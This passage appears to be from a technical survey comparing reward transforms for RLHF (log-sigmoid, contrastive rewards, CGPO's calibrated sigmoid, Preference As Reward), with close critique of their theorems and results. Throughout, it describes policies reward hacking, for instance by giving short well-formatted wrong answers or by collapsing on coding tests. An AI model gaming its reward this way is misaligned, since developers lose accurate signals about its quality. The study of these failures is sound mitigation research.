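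These runs could benefit from both the logical AND and the reduction in hacking. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues also used the combined rewards to pick replies by best-of-k (another name for best-of-N), with k up to 191. This involves no training, so no optimiser can push the model towards strange text, and the output stays close to the starting model. The usual formula, log k − (k − 1)/k, gives a divergence of about 4.3 at k = 191, while some of the PPO policies reached about 14.

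The transform preserves the order of a single reward model's scores, so best-of-k with one model would pick the same reply with or without it. When the scores of two models are summed, the transform can change which reply ranks first, and the transformed sum did clearly better than the raw sum. It also did better in the PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain near the starting model comes from the logical AND, and that the reduction in reward hacking adds to it farther away. Consistent with this, the transformed sum produced replies with similar scores on the two properties under both best-of-191 and PPO, while the raw sum often produced replies that were high on one and low on the other.

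The win rule in this experiment is a logical AND of helpfulness and harmlessness, so it measures what the transformed sum is designed to achieve. A developer willing to give up some harmlessness for much more helpfulness might rank the policies differently. The largest reported gains come from this comparison, which was judged only by T5-XXL, a model trained on the same data as the reward models.

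The underlying problem persists in newer models. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Over five steps of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The policy had settled on short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three rewards. Each reward worked as intended, and the failure came from adding them. A strict AND would have given those answers nothing, but it would also have left the policy little to learn from while correct answers were rare. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training to favour whichever reward is lagging, and they don't test the log-sigmoid.

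### How far the judges can be trusted

No people rated the trained models, so the case for the transform depends on the two automatic judges. In their study of reward model ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues found that training against one reward model may fail to raise the score from another trained on the same data. A second model can therefore expose some reward hacking, which is why Wang and colleagues used T5-XXL. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found that some kinds of hacking survived even when they combined several reward models, because all the models made similar errors. If the human labels favour confident answers, for instance, T5-base and T5-XXL will probably both learn to favour them, and both would then give higher scores to a policy that exploits this.

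The PaLM 2 judge was not trained on these labels, so its agreement with T5-XXL is stronger evidence than agreement from a second T5 model would be. However, it comes from the same family as the policy and might share its biases. Running the judge on both orders of the responses addresses position bias, but Wang and colleagues did not correct for length, and AI judges often favor longer answers. The cap of 256 tokens per reply limits how large this effect could be.

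The small reward model also makes it hard to know how large the benefit would be elsewhere. With 220 million parameters, it probably makes more exploitable mistakes than the reward models developers use now, so any remedy has more to correct. There may be no benefit at all in other set-ups. When Fu and colleagues later trained Gemma2-2B with the log-sigmoid, its length-corrected win rate against the starting model was only 47.6%.

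Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained on the same Anthropic data with their utility-inspired transform, but their work is not an independent check of the log-sigmoid. They compared their transform only with a plain sum of raw scores and never ran the log-sigmoid, and one of them, Chirag Nagpal, co-wrote the log-sigmoid paper. They presented a new version of their work at a workshop in May 2026, with the same results and still no comparison with the log-sigmoid.

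Their appendix does, however, give some idea of how much results vary between such runs. Of the 24 settings they tried for their curve, three reduce it to a straight line with a slope of 1, which only adds a constant (10, 1 or −5) to every harmlessness score. Adding a constant doesn't change the ideal policy, so these runs should have matched the untransformed baseline. Counting ties as half a win, the judge preferred them to the baseline 49–55% of the time on harmlessness and 51–63% on helpfulness. Chance may explain the spread, or the constant may have made the critic's predictions harder to learn.

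The setting they selected scored 61% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness by the same measure. The harmlessness gain is larger than the gain from any constant they tried, but they selected this setting from 24 attempts. The helpfulness figure is well within the noise.

Wang and colleagues don't report repeating their runs with different random seeds either, so a small gap between any two of their policies would be weak evidence. Their evidence is stronger than a single comparison because the transform did better across the whole range of KL penalties, for both properties and with both judges. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the points on each curve share a reward model, a starting model and a dataset, so it doesn't show that another reward model would give the same result. Neither the centring nor the log-sigmoid helped when they tried it alone, so the result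 also depends on the choice of reference.

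## Two 2024 systems that compare with a baseline response: contrastive rewards and Meta's CGPO

Two other systems from 2024 score responses against a reference, which both call a baseline response. The contrastive rewards method subtracts the reference score without transforming the difference, while Meta's CGPO puts the difference through a plain sigmoid.

### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, use the starting model's average score on each prompt as the reference. Before reinforcement learning begins, they sample k responses to every training prompt from the starting model, score them with the reward model and store the average, c(x). During PPO, the reward for a new response is r(x, y) − c(x), the centred score without a sigmoid or log-sigmoid transform. They sample the baseline responses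 only once, so the method adds little computation to training.

The main experiments used k = 5 and started both the policies and the reward models from Llama 7B, an open model from Meta. The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, OpenAI's collection of Reddit posts with competing summaries, and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU).

### What subtraction can and can't change

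Subtracting c(x) does not change the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, because c(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels out, just as the reward model's arbitrary offset does. This holds even if c(x) is a bad estimate from a single sample, as long as it stays fixed for each prompt. Any gain from subtraction must therefore come from the optimisation process.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards of all responses to a prompt also leaves the average update unchanged in basic policy-gradient training, which adjusts each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. The subtraction pushes every response down, but because the probabilities must still sum to one, these pushes cancel on average. They don't cancel within a small batch, so a well-chosen constant makes the updates less noisy. PPO's critic already reduces this noise, but it has to learn each prompt's typical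 score first.

Suppose the critic can't yet tell the two prompts apart and predicts the overall average, 2, for both. The tax answers that scored 7 and 5 then get advantages of +5 and +3, and the limericks that scored −1 and −3 get −3 and −5. As a result, PPO makes the worse tax answer more likely and the better limerick less likely. If the starting model averages 6 on the tax question and −2 on the limerick prompt, subtracting those averages gives each pair rewards of +1 and −1, and a critic that predicts 0 everywhere is good enough.

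Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO makes different updates with two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, if the critic starts from the same place. Their algorithm has no critic and learns from the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, it had a 57% win rate against PPO on Anthropic's data. But it also updates whole responses instead of individual tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic.

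### The authors' explanation

Shen and colleagues explain the benefit differently, using a simplified model in which every score is 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that the reward model gives a bad response a 1, c₁ the chance that it gives a good response a 0, and p the chance that the policy's response is good. Their theorem puts the average contrastive reward for a prompt at

(1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the two scores differ) · (2p − 1).

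"Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards" presents the first factor as a discount for prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, the second as encouragement to improve on the starting model, and the third as a lower weight for hard prompts. According to the paper, subtraction also makes the reward less sensitive to noise and reduces variance.

Even without a reference, the reward model's errors shrink the gap between good and bad responses by the same factor, because the average raw score is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p. The discount therefore doesn't come from the subtraction. The formula also generally fails at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model and the average difference must be zero. With a perfect reward model and p = 0.8, it gives 0.32 × 0.6, or about 0.19, instead of zero. The proof assumes that the two scores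 are equally likely to match whether the new response is good or bad, but in this example they match 80% of the time if it is good and 20% if it is bad. Variance reduction is the more convincing part of the explanation.

In their experiments, they also rescaled the reward after subtracting the baseline. Their PPO code originally divided rewards by a running standard deviation, but they removed that step because they found it slowed learning. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by λ, the running average of the raw score divided by the running average of the contrastive reward, to bring it to the same scale as the raw score. They don't make clear whether the ordinary PPO runs also dropped the division.

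Multiplying by λ can move the optimum, unlike subtracting the baseline. Maximising λz − β · KL is equivalent to maximising z − (β/λ) · KL, so λ = 4 would cut the effective KL coefficient from the paper's 0.05 to 0.0125. The average contrastive reward starts near zero, which could make λ very large early in training, and the paper describes no cap. λ also brings back the raw score's arbitrary offset, since adding 8 to every raw score would change λ.

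### Results for contrastive rewards

GPT-4 compared the policies' answers in both orders. When the result was a tie or changed with the order, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. The table gives the combined results for contrastive rewards against ordinary PPO.

| Task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 48.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
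| Summaries | 59% | 13% | 31% |
| PKU safety | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% |

The summary row adds up to 103% in the original. The main results table lists 58% wins, 7% ties and 35% losses for helpfulness, but these are probably a copying error, because the same three numbers appear there for another comparison on summaries. The helpfulness row above therefore uses the figures from the experiment on sample size.

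In that experiment, the winning margin on helpfulness grew from 2.9 points with one reference sample to 18.5 with five. The margin on harmlessness fell from 15.7 points with one sample to 11.7 with three, then rose to 17.7 with five, without a clear trend. The summary results for one and three samples show more losses than wins, but the margins printed beside them are positive.

Contrastive rewards also beat PPO when two outside reward models judged the responses, but the size of the gain depended on the judge. Win rates with UltraRM were 54% on Anthropic's data, 74% on summaries and 52% on PKU safety, while those with PairRM were 76% or 77% on all three. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, contrastive rewards made almost no difference to MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10 (6.90, against 6.88 for PPO), but they cut the average success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers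 from 11.6% to 4.3%.

Shen and colleagues also found that contrastive rewards raised scores most on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly, which they describe as challenging. Some may have scored poorly only because of a low offset. The finding still fits the critic explanation, because an untrained critic would wrongly discourage good responses to low-scoring prompts, as it did with the better limerick.

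There is decent evidence that the full procedure beat their version of PPO, but much weaker evidence that subtraction was the reason. They don't report how far the policies moved from the starting model, so a weaker effective KL penalty could account for part of the gain. Wang and colleagues tried centring alone without success, which is further reason to doubt that subtraction explains the improvement.

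### CGPO's calibrated reward

At Meta, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, proposed Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a system for training one model on several tasks at once. Its "calibrated reward" is exactly the sigmoid transform:

R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

Xu and colleagues had two practical reasons for using this reward, for which Fu and colleagues later developed a theory. First, raw scores for different prompts may cover different ranges. This matters especially for CRPG, CGPO's policy-gradient algorithm, because it subtracts the average reward of a batch containing many prompts and has no critic that could learn to correct for each prompt's arbitrary offset. With raw scores, those offsets would affect the updates. Second, a bounded reward prevents one response with an extreme raw score from dominating an update.

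The calibrated rewards are only partly comparable across prompts, because each one measures an answer against that prompt's reference. A mediocre answer that scores 2 points above a terrible reference gets 0.88, while an excellent answer that ties with an excellent reference gets 0.5.

Developers can reuse prompts from earlier training data and take the example answer or the preferred answer as the reference response, or they can sample one from the starting model before reinforcement learning begins. Xu and colleagues don't specify which they used in their experiments.

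With a sigmoid, the choice of reference response affects which policy is optimal as well as how training reaches it. If two responses score 7 and 5 and the reference scores 6, their calibrated rewards differ by 0.46. If the reference scores 2, they differ by 0.04. Contrastive rewards would differ by 2 in both cases.

### Combining the sigmoid with judges

CGPO adds pass/fail judges for qualities that reward models measure badly. Some judges are programs that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, run code against tests, or check whether a response follows instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. Others are language models that check for factual errors, unsafe content or needless refusals. Each task has its own set of judges, and in CRPG a response that fails any of them receives a reward of 0 instead of its calibrated reward.

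Xu and colleagues give an example of why the judges are needed. Their reward model gave a score of 4.75 to a solution that dropped a minus sign and answered 15, but 4.59 to a correct solution that answered −15. If the reference score were 4, the sigmoid would turn these into 0.68 and 0.64, which narrows the gap but still favours the wrong answer. The mathematics judge would set the wrong answer's reward to 0 and leave the correct answer's at 0.64.

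This rule works because failing responses get 0 and the sigmoid is always positive, so any response that passes scores higher than any that fails. Raw scores can be negative, so a failing response could score higher than a passing one. The log-sigmoid is always negative, so every failing response would score higher than every passing one.

CRPG also needs positive rewards for its version of the KL penalty. This penalty multiplies the reward by a factor that falls to zero as a response becomes much more likely under the policy than under the starting model. If the reward were negative, the factor would raise it towards zero, which would encourage the policy to move away from the starting model.

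The other two training algorithms in CGPO rely less on the sigmoid. CRRAFT samples several responses, discards those that fail a judge or drift too far from the reference model, and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one left. The sigmoid affects how much weight that response gets, but not which response CRRAFT keeps. CODPO doesn't use the calibrated reward. It picks the best passing response and the worst failing one by raw score, then trains the policy to prefer the first.

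### Results against PPO

The experiments used Llama 3 70B and covered chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, user engagement, and harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues briefly trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. All the runs below started from this warm-up model and lasted 600 steps. The PPO run used one reward model trained on the combined data, while CGPO used three separate ones.

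| Benchmark | Warm-up | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 75 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval (coding), no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP (coding), no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
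| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |

CRPG and CRRAFT beat PPO on most benchmarks, though often by only a few points. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the results above show gains of 1.1 for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT. On safety, CRPG wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than PPO (4% against 12%) but gave slightly more unsafe answers (5% against 3%).

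The most striking difference is PPO's collapse on coding when the prompt included no examples, which Xu and colleagues attribute to severe reward hacking. With four examples in the prompt, the PPO policy still solved over 60% of problems, so it probably could still program but had stopped giving its answers in a form that the tests could run.

These comparisons can't show how much the sigmoid contributed. Besides the calibrated reward, CRPG differs from the PPO run in its judges, reward models, KL penalty, task-specific settings and lack of a critic, and no ablation changes the calibrated reward alone. Such an ablation would take some redesign, since raw scores don't work with CGPO's multiplications.

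The closest thing to a test of the sigmoid was a run that removed all the judges from CRPG and kept everything else. Zero-shot coding performance fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as it had with PPO, so in this set-up the sigmoid was not enough to prevent the collapse without the judges. There was no matching run without the sigmoid, so we can't tell whether it delayed the collapse or made it less severe.

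In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to maximise its predicted chance of beating a reference response. It averaged 52.3 on their internal tests, compared with 50.9 for PPO. However, they also replaced the reward model with one that takes both responses as input and gave the critic access to the reference, so here too the modest gain could have come from any of these changes.

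## Preference As Reward: the sigmoid proposal and its theory

Xu and colleagues put a sigmoid into CGPO because their algorithm needed positive rewards on a common scale, without arguing that it was the best curve. Fu and colleagues argue that it is, and they recommend the sigmoid transform as a remedy for reward hacking in its own right. They first posted their paper in February 2025 and have revised it repeatedly, most recently in November 2026. They support their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), with two design principles and two theorems.

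### The formula and the algorithm

For each prompt, PAR samples M reference responses y₁, …, y_M from the starting model and scores them with the reward model. The reward for a new response y is

R(x, y) = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m)), summed over the M references.

The default is M = 10 references, though a single reference worked about as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the probability that the new response beats one reference. The average is therefore the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat an answer from the starting model.

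PAR applies the sigmoid to each score difference, then averages the results. Suppose two references score 2 and 6 and the new response scores 6. Its chances of beating them are about 98% and 50%, so its PAR reward is 0.74. Averaging the reference scores first would give z = 2 and a reward of 0.88, which overstates how often it wins. Varied reference scores also spread the reward curve over a wider range. At a score of 4, midway between the two references, the slope is 0.105, compared with 0.25 for a single reference at 4.

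With many references, PAR comes close to the share of the starting model's responses that a given response outscores, a quantity from Balashankar and colleagues' work. But PAR counts a narrow win as barely more than half a win, rather than a full one.

PAR also gives every prompt the same average reward, 0.5, at the start of training. The policy and the starting model are then identical, so a new response is as likely to score above a reference as below it. Even if the starting model writes bad limericks, their average reward is 0.5, because PAR compares them with other limericks from the same model.

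Fu and colleagues' training loop is PPO with a few additions. The policy generates a response, the starting model generates the references, and the reward model scores them all. The algorithm subtracts 0.01 from the response's raw score for each token beyond 300, but doesn't apply this penalty to the references. It then puts the adjusted score through the PAR formula and gives the policy the result as a reward at the last token. Every token also has a KL penalty, equal to 0.005 times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

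Because the length penalty is applied before the sigmoid, its effect on the reward depends on how well the response already scores. A 500-token response loses 2 points of raw score. If it would otherwise have tied with the reference, its reward falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If it would have led by 6 points, its reward falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. With raw scores, the reward falls by 2 points in both cases. Fu and colleagues applied the same penalty to every method they compared, so it had much less effect on high-scoring responses under PAR. Under any increasing transform, though, an extra 100 tokens past the first 300 increases the reward only if it raises the raw score by more than 1 point.

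The critic starts as a copy of the reward model. This suits a run on raw scores, which the critic can already roughly predict. Under PAR, the critic has to learn to predict numbers between 0 and 1, so it starts on the wrong scale.

PAR can only help algorithms that use the size of the reward. Fu and colleagues point out that PAR makes no difference to online DPO, which samples two responses and trains the policy to prefer the one the reward model scores higher.

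### Two design principles

The first principle is that the reward should be bounded. In their abstract for the 2025 ICML, a machine learning conference, Fu and colleagues asked only for an upper bound, which the log-sigmoid has. In their November 2026 abstract, they ask for a bounded reward. The log-sigmoid doesn't meet this requirement because it has no lower bound.

Their main argument for a bound supports only the older wording. They argue that a reward model's scores carry little meaning above some threshold, around 6 in their main runs, so a policy shouldn't gain more reward by exceeding it. This is a good reason for an upper bound but not for a lower one, because a very low score may be accurate.

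Under the second principle, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. PAR does this on average, since the centred score starts near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, and grows from there. (An earlier version of the paper listed using centred scores as a separate principle.) But some responses start below the reference. At z = −4, for example, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so as the score grows, the reward rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

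The log-sigmoid fits the second principle better, because its slope decreases throughout from left to right. No curve can satisfy both principles everywhere, because a curve that rises along the entire number line with a slope that never increases must fall without limit towards the left. A reward with a lower bound must therefore flatten out for bad responses.

Fu and colleagues concede that the principles are imprecise, since they don't specify how high the bound should be or how fast the reward should approach it. Changing the height of the bound is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient, but no adjustment to that coefficient can reproduce a change in steepness. For example, a reward of σ(2z) saturates at half the lead that σ(z) needs. The only basis for choosing the standard steepness is the interpretation of σ(z) as a probability.

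### One objective, three curves

Raw scores, the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid all fit into a framework that predates PAR. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a policy that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from some fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The best policy again multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), where the reward is now the average of Ψ(p) over the comparison responses. Ψ plays the same role as h in Zhang and Ranganath's later work, so under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds gives the same optimum as raw scores, the logarithm gives the log-sigmoid transform, and Ψ(p) = p gives the sigmoid transform. With the starting model as the comparison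 policy, the reward in this last case is the quantity that PAR estimates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that one could optimise it by ordinary RLHF with the win probability as the reward. They thought this could require a lot of resources, and they also wanted to avoid relying on Bradley-Terry, so they developed a method that trains directly on preference pairs without a reward model. PAR adopts their objective but takes its probabilities from a Bradley-Terry reward model, so it keeps that assumption and the errors that come with it.

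Their argument for a bounded Ψ is more persuasive than the threshold argument, and it does give a reason for a floor. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and people in the data always prefer the first. Bradley-Terry can only match a probability of 1 with an infinite gap between the scores. If Ψ is the log-odds, the best policy therefore never gives the second answer, however large β is, and the KL penalty has no effect.

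This is a problem unless people always prefer the first answer. If they prefer it 80% of the time and the dataset has only three comparisons, all three will favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The policy then rules out an answer that one person in five would have chosen.

With Ψ(p) = p, the KL penalty remains effective. Against an equal mix of the two answers, the first wins 75% of the time and the second 25%, if comparing an answer with itself counts as a coin toss. The rewards differ by only 0.5, so at β = 1 the best policy gives the first answer 62% of the time and the second 38%. More generally, a bounded reward limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model.

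The logarithm fails this test because the second answer never beats the first, so its average log-probability of winning is minus infinity and the best policy drops it at any β. Wang and colleagues present their transform partly as a way to incorporate Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' point about boundedness, but the log-sigmoid incorporates only the part about very good responses.

The failure is much milder in practice when developers train a reward model, because regularisation and limited training keep its scores finite even on one-sided data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting is why standard RLHF may be more robust than DPO. Their example is mainly a criticism of DPO, which has no separate reward model to underfit. For RLHF, it shows the direction of the error that the raw score and the logarithm produce when data are sparse, but not its size.

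### Very bad answers

The three curves differ most for bad responses, for example when one response has a 1% chance of beating the reference and another has a 10% chance. For each pair of responses, the table shows how much the best policy at β = 1 favours the better one, relative to the starting model.

| Chance of beating the reference | Raw scores | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 11 | 10 | 1.09 |
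| 50% → 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 1.49 |
| 99% → 99.9% | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

As before, the raw-score factor is a ratio of odds and the log-sigmoid factor is a ratio of probabilities. The sigmoid factor is e raised to the difference between the probabilities, so it is e^0.09 in the first row.

Raising the probability that a response is preferred to the reference from 1% to 10% increases the log-sigmoid reward by 2.30, nearly four times the 0.59 gained by raising it from 50% to 90%. The sigmoid reward increases by 0.09 for the first improvement and 0.40 for the second. The raw score rises by similar amounts in both cases, 2.40 and 2.20.

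If the aim is to win as many comparisons as possible, the sigmoid's priorities are correct, since the first improvement wins 9 more comparisons in a hundred and the second wins 40 more. If the aim is to avoid terrible answers, the log-sigmoid's priorities make more sense. A medical chatbot that usually beats its predecessor but occasionally gives dangerous advice might score well under PAR. (This assumes that the reward model recognises the dangerous advice.)

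The factor of 1.09 depends heavily on setting β to 1. At the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, it becomes e^18, or about 66 million, so the ideal policy would hardly ever give the 1% response if it could give the 10% one. The sigmoid's weak incentive still matters because PPO improves the policy through small, noisy steps. If one prompt's responses in a batch have rewards between 0.01 and 0.10 and another's have rewards between 0.50 and 0.90, the differences on the second prompt are over four times as large, so they will have more influence on the update.

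I don't think the sigmoid's flatness at low scores hurts PAR much early in training. When training begins and rewards average 0.5 on every prompt, a response with a 1% chance of winning is an unlucky draw among better ones. PPO discourages it nearly as strongly as it would a response with a 10% chance, because both are far below average, and the probability shifts to the better responses. The flatness would do more harm if almost everything the policy wrote for a prompt fell on that part of the curve. That could happen if the references were far better than anything the policy can write, or if the policy had already deteriorated badly. In the second case, recovery would depend mostly on the KL penalty.

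### The return-variance theorem

Fu and colleagues' first theorem concerns the return, which is the sum of all rewards from some token to the end of the response. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward k tokens ahead by d^k. (Fu and colleagues call the discount γ, but Wang and colleagues use that letter for the KL coefficient.) The theorem states that if every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, and d is below 1, then

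variance of the return ≤ 1/(1 − d)².

The return can't exceed 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), and it can't fall below −1/(1 − d). The variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the square of the interval's width. The width here is 2/(1 − d), so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − d)².

Fu and colleagues say that this explains why the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. But their PPO runs used a discount of 1, where 1/(1 − d)² is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. A discount slightly below 1 wouldn't help much, because at d = 0.99 the theorem allows a variance of up to 10,000 for a reward between 0 and 1.

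A simpler argument shows that PAR's returns vary little, which the published proof doesn't establish for the published experiments. PAR gives its reward only at the last token, so without discounting it contributes a single number between 0 and 1 to the return, with variance at most 1/4. The KL penalty changes the return by only 0.005 per nat, so its effect stays small unless the policy has changed a lot.

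Low variance is less clearly a benefit in itself. Dividing every raw score by 100 would cut the variance by a factor of 10,000 without making the scores more informative. Critic loss also depends on the scale of the rewards, because it is a squared error. If two critics are equally good relative to the range of their rewards, but one set of rewards spans 6 points and the other spans 1, the first critic's loss is 36 times as large. Fu and colleagues' PPO also rescales the advantages to a standard size before each update, which removes much of the effect of overall scale.

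The better argument for bounded rewards is that they limit the effect of outliers. Suppose the critic predicts the same value for four responses, whose centred scores are −1, 0, 1 and 20. The response that scores 20 is probably a reward hack. The table shows the four advantages after PPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

| Centred score | Advantage from centred scores | Advantage from the sigmoid |
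|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.69 | −1.31 |
| 0 | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 1.38 |

Without the sigmoid, the outlier raises the average so much that the response at 1 gets a negative advantage, and PPO reduces its probability almost as strongly as that of the response at −1. With the sigmoid, PPO makes the two weaker responses less likely and the response at 1 more likely. The outlier still gets the largest advantage, so the sigmoid doesn't prevent the hack, but it preserves what the policy can learn from the other three responses.

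Zhang and Ranganath's training runs provide some evidence for this benefit. In some runs, the reward came from the same judge model that later evaluated the policies. The policy therefore had no gap between reward and evaluation to exploit, so any difference between curves had to come from the objective or from how well PPO optimised it. Win probability beat log-odds in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered two datasets and four KL coefficients. On Anthropic's data at the smallest coefficient, the policy trained on win probability had a 65% win rate against the starting model, compared with 42% for log-odds.

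The advantage disappeared with a learned Bradley-Terry reward model, the setting PAR is designed for. Win probability then beat raw scores in only two of eight comparisons, both times by less than a point. The test is slightly unfair to the sigmoid, because sampling a reference added noise to its runs but not to the raw-score runs. Even so, the results give only modest support to the idea that bounded rewards are easier to optimise.

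### The minimum-variance theorem

The second theorem is supposed to justify the sigmoid specifically. Imagine a judge who compares a response with the reference and returns B = 1 if the response wins, which happens with probability σ(z), and B = 0 if it loses. A basic policy-gradient method could use B as the reward, updating the policy in proportion to B times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Fu and colleagues prove that, among all rewards whose average is σ(z) for each prompt and response, σ(z) itself gives the update with the smallest variance.

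The proof splits the variance of the update into two parts. The first comes from which prompt and response the algorithm draws, and it is the same for every reward in the comparison. The second comes from randomness in the reward once the prompt and response are fixed. This second part is zero for σ(z) and positive for any reward that still varies.

This is correct and has a practical use. Take two responses to the same prompt, with a 60% and a 50% chance of beating the reference. If the policy learns from one win-or-lose verdict on each, the better response gets the higher reward 30% of the time, the worse one gets it 20% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. If the policy learns from the probabilities, the better response always gets the higher reward. A developer whose reward model or AI judge can supply a probability should therefore use it instead of a win-or-lose verdict.

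The same reasoning supports averaging over references. The theorem treats the reference as fixed, but PAR samples its references, so the reward for a given response is still partly random. Averaging over ten references instead of one reduces this variance tenfold.

However, the theorem doesn't show that σ(z) is a better reward than log σ(z) or the raw score, although Fu and colleagues write that it justifies their choice of sigmoid-like functions. It covers only rewards whose average is σ(z), and the same proof works for any other target. Among rewards that average log σ(z), for example, log σ(z) itself has the least variance, and the same holds for the raw score. Dropping the restriction on the average wouldn't help, because a reward of 0 for every response would then have the lowest variance and teach the policy nothing.

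The theorem also doesn't cover reward hacking, because it assumes that σ(z) is the true probability of a win and that only random noise around it needs to be removed. When a policy hacks the reward, σ(z) itself is wrong, and removing the noise makes the policy learn the hack more reliably.

The better justification for PAR's exact curve comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' framework, where the curve rewards the policy for winning comparisons. That argument requires the reward model's probabilities to be about right, and Fu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the exact probabilities may not matter much. Steeper curves such as σ(2z) and σ(3z) gave similar win rates to σ(z), although σ(2z) turns a 73% chance of winning into 88%. The hyperbolic tangent also did about as well, but it isn't really a separate test of the shape because it equals 2σ(2z) − 1, which is σ(2z) rescaled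 and shifted.

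## Gemma training runs comparing the sigmoid with other remedies

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with untreated PPO and seven other remedies for reward hacking. After a fixed amount of training, the PAR policy was the best of the nine. The log-sigmoid policy was slightly worse than the model it started from, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. But the January 2026 version of the paper also gives results for the best checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training), and in those results log-sigmoid did better than PAR.

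### The set-up

The main runs all used Gemma2-2B and UltraFeedback Binarized, a public collection of instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Fu and colleagues removed long examples and ones with doubtful labels, which left about 33,000 for training and 256 for testing. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on the preferred responses to get the starting model, and trained another copy as the reward model. The reward model agreed with the recorded preference on about 70% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, which still left plenty of errors for a policy to exploit.

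Fu and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO for one pass through the training prompts, using a KL coefficient of 0.005. Every tenth of a pass, DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's answers to the 256 test prompts with the starting model's, judging each pair in both orders. After the full pass, they ran AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates below are against the starting model on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

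| Method | How it works | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Averages the sigmoid of the lead over each of ten references | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| Min-max | Rescales raw scores using the lowest and highest seen so far | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
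| Log-sigmoid | Measures the lead over the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Untreated PPO | Uses the raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardising | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipping | Cuts raw scores off one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Regularisation | Adds a squared penalty to the reward model's training loss | 0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |
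| ODIN | Gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and uses only the second | 0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |

### Results after one pass

Four of the seven other remedies did no better than PPO alone. The ODIN policy produced the longest answers, although ODIN is meant to stop rewarding length.

The log-sigmoid result is better than it looks. Without the length correction, the policy beat the starting model 53.8% of the time, and it scored higher than WARM on MT-Bench. It did not collapse the way the untreated policy did.

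Fu and colleagues claimed in their ICML 2025 abstract that PAR's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing approaches. But its lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 without it. The November 2026 abstract no longer gives a figure.

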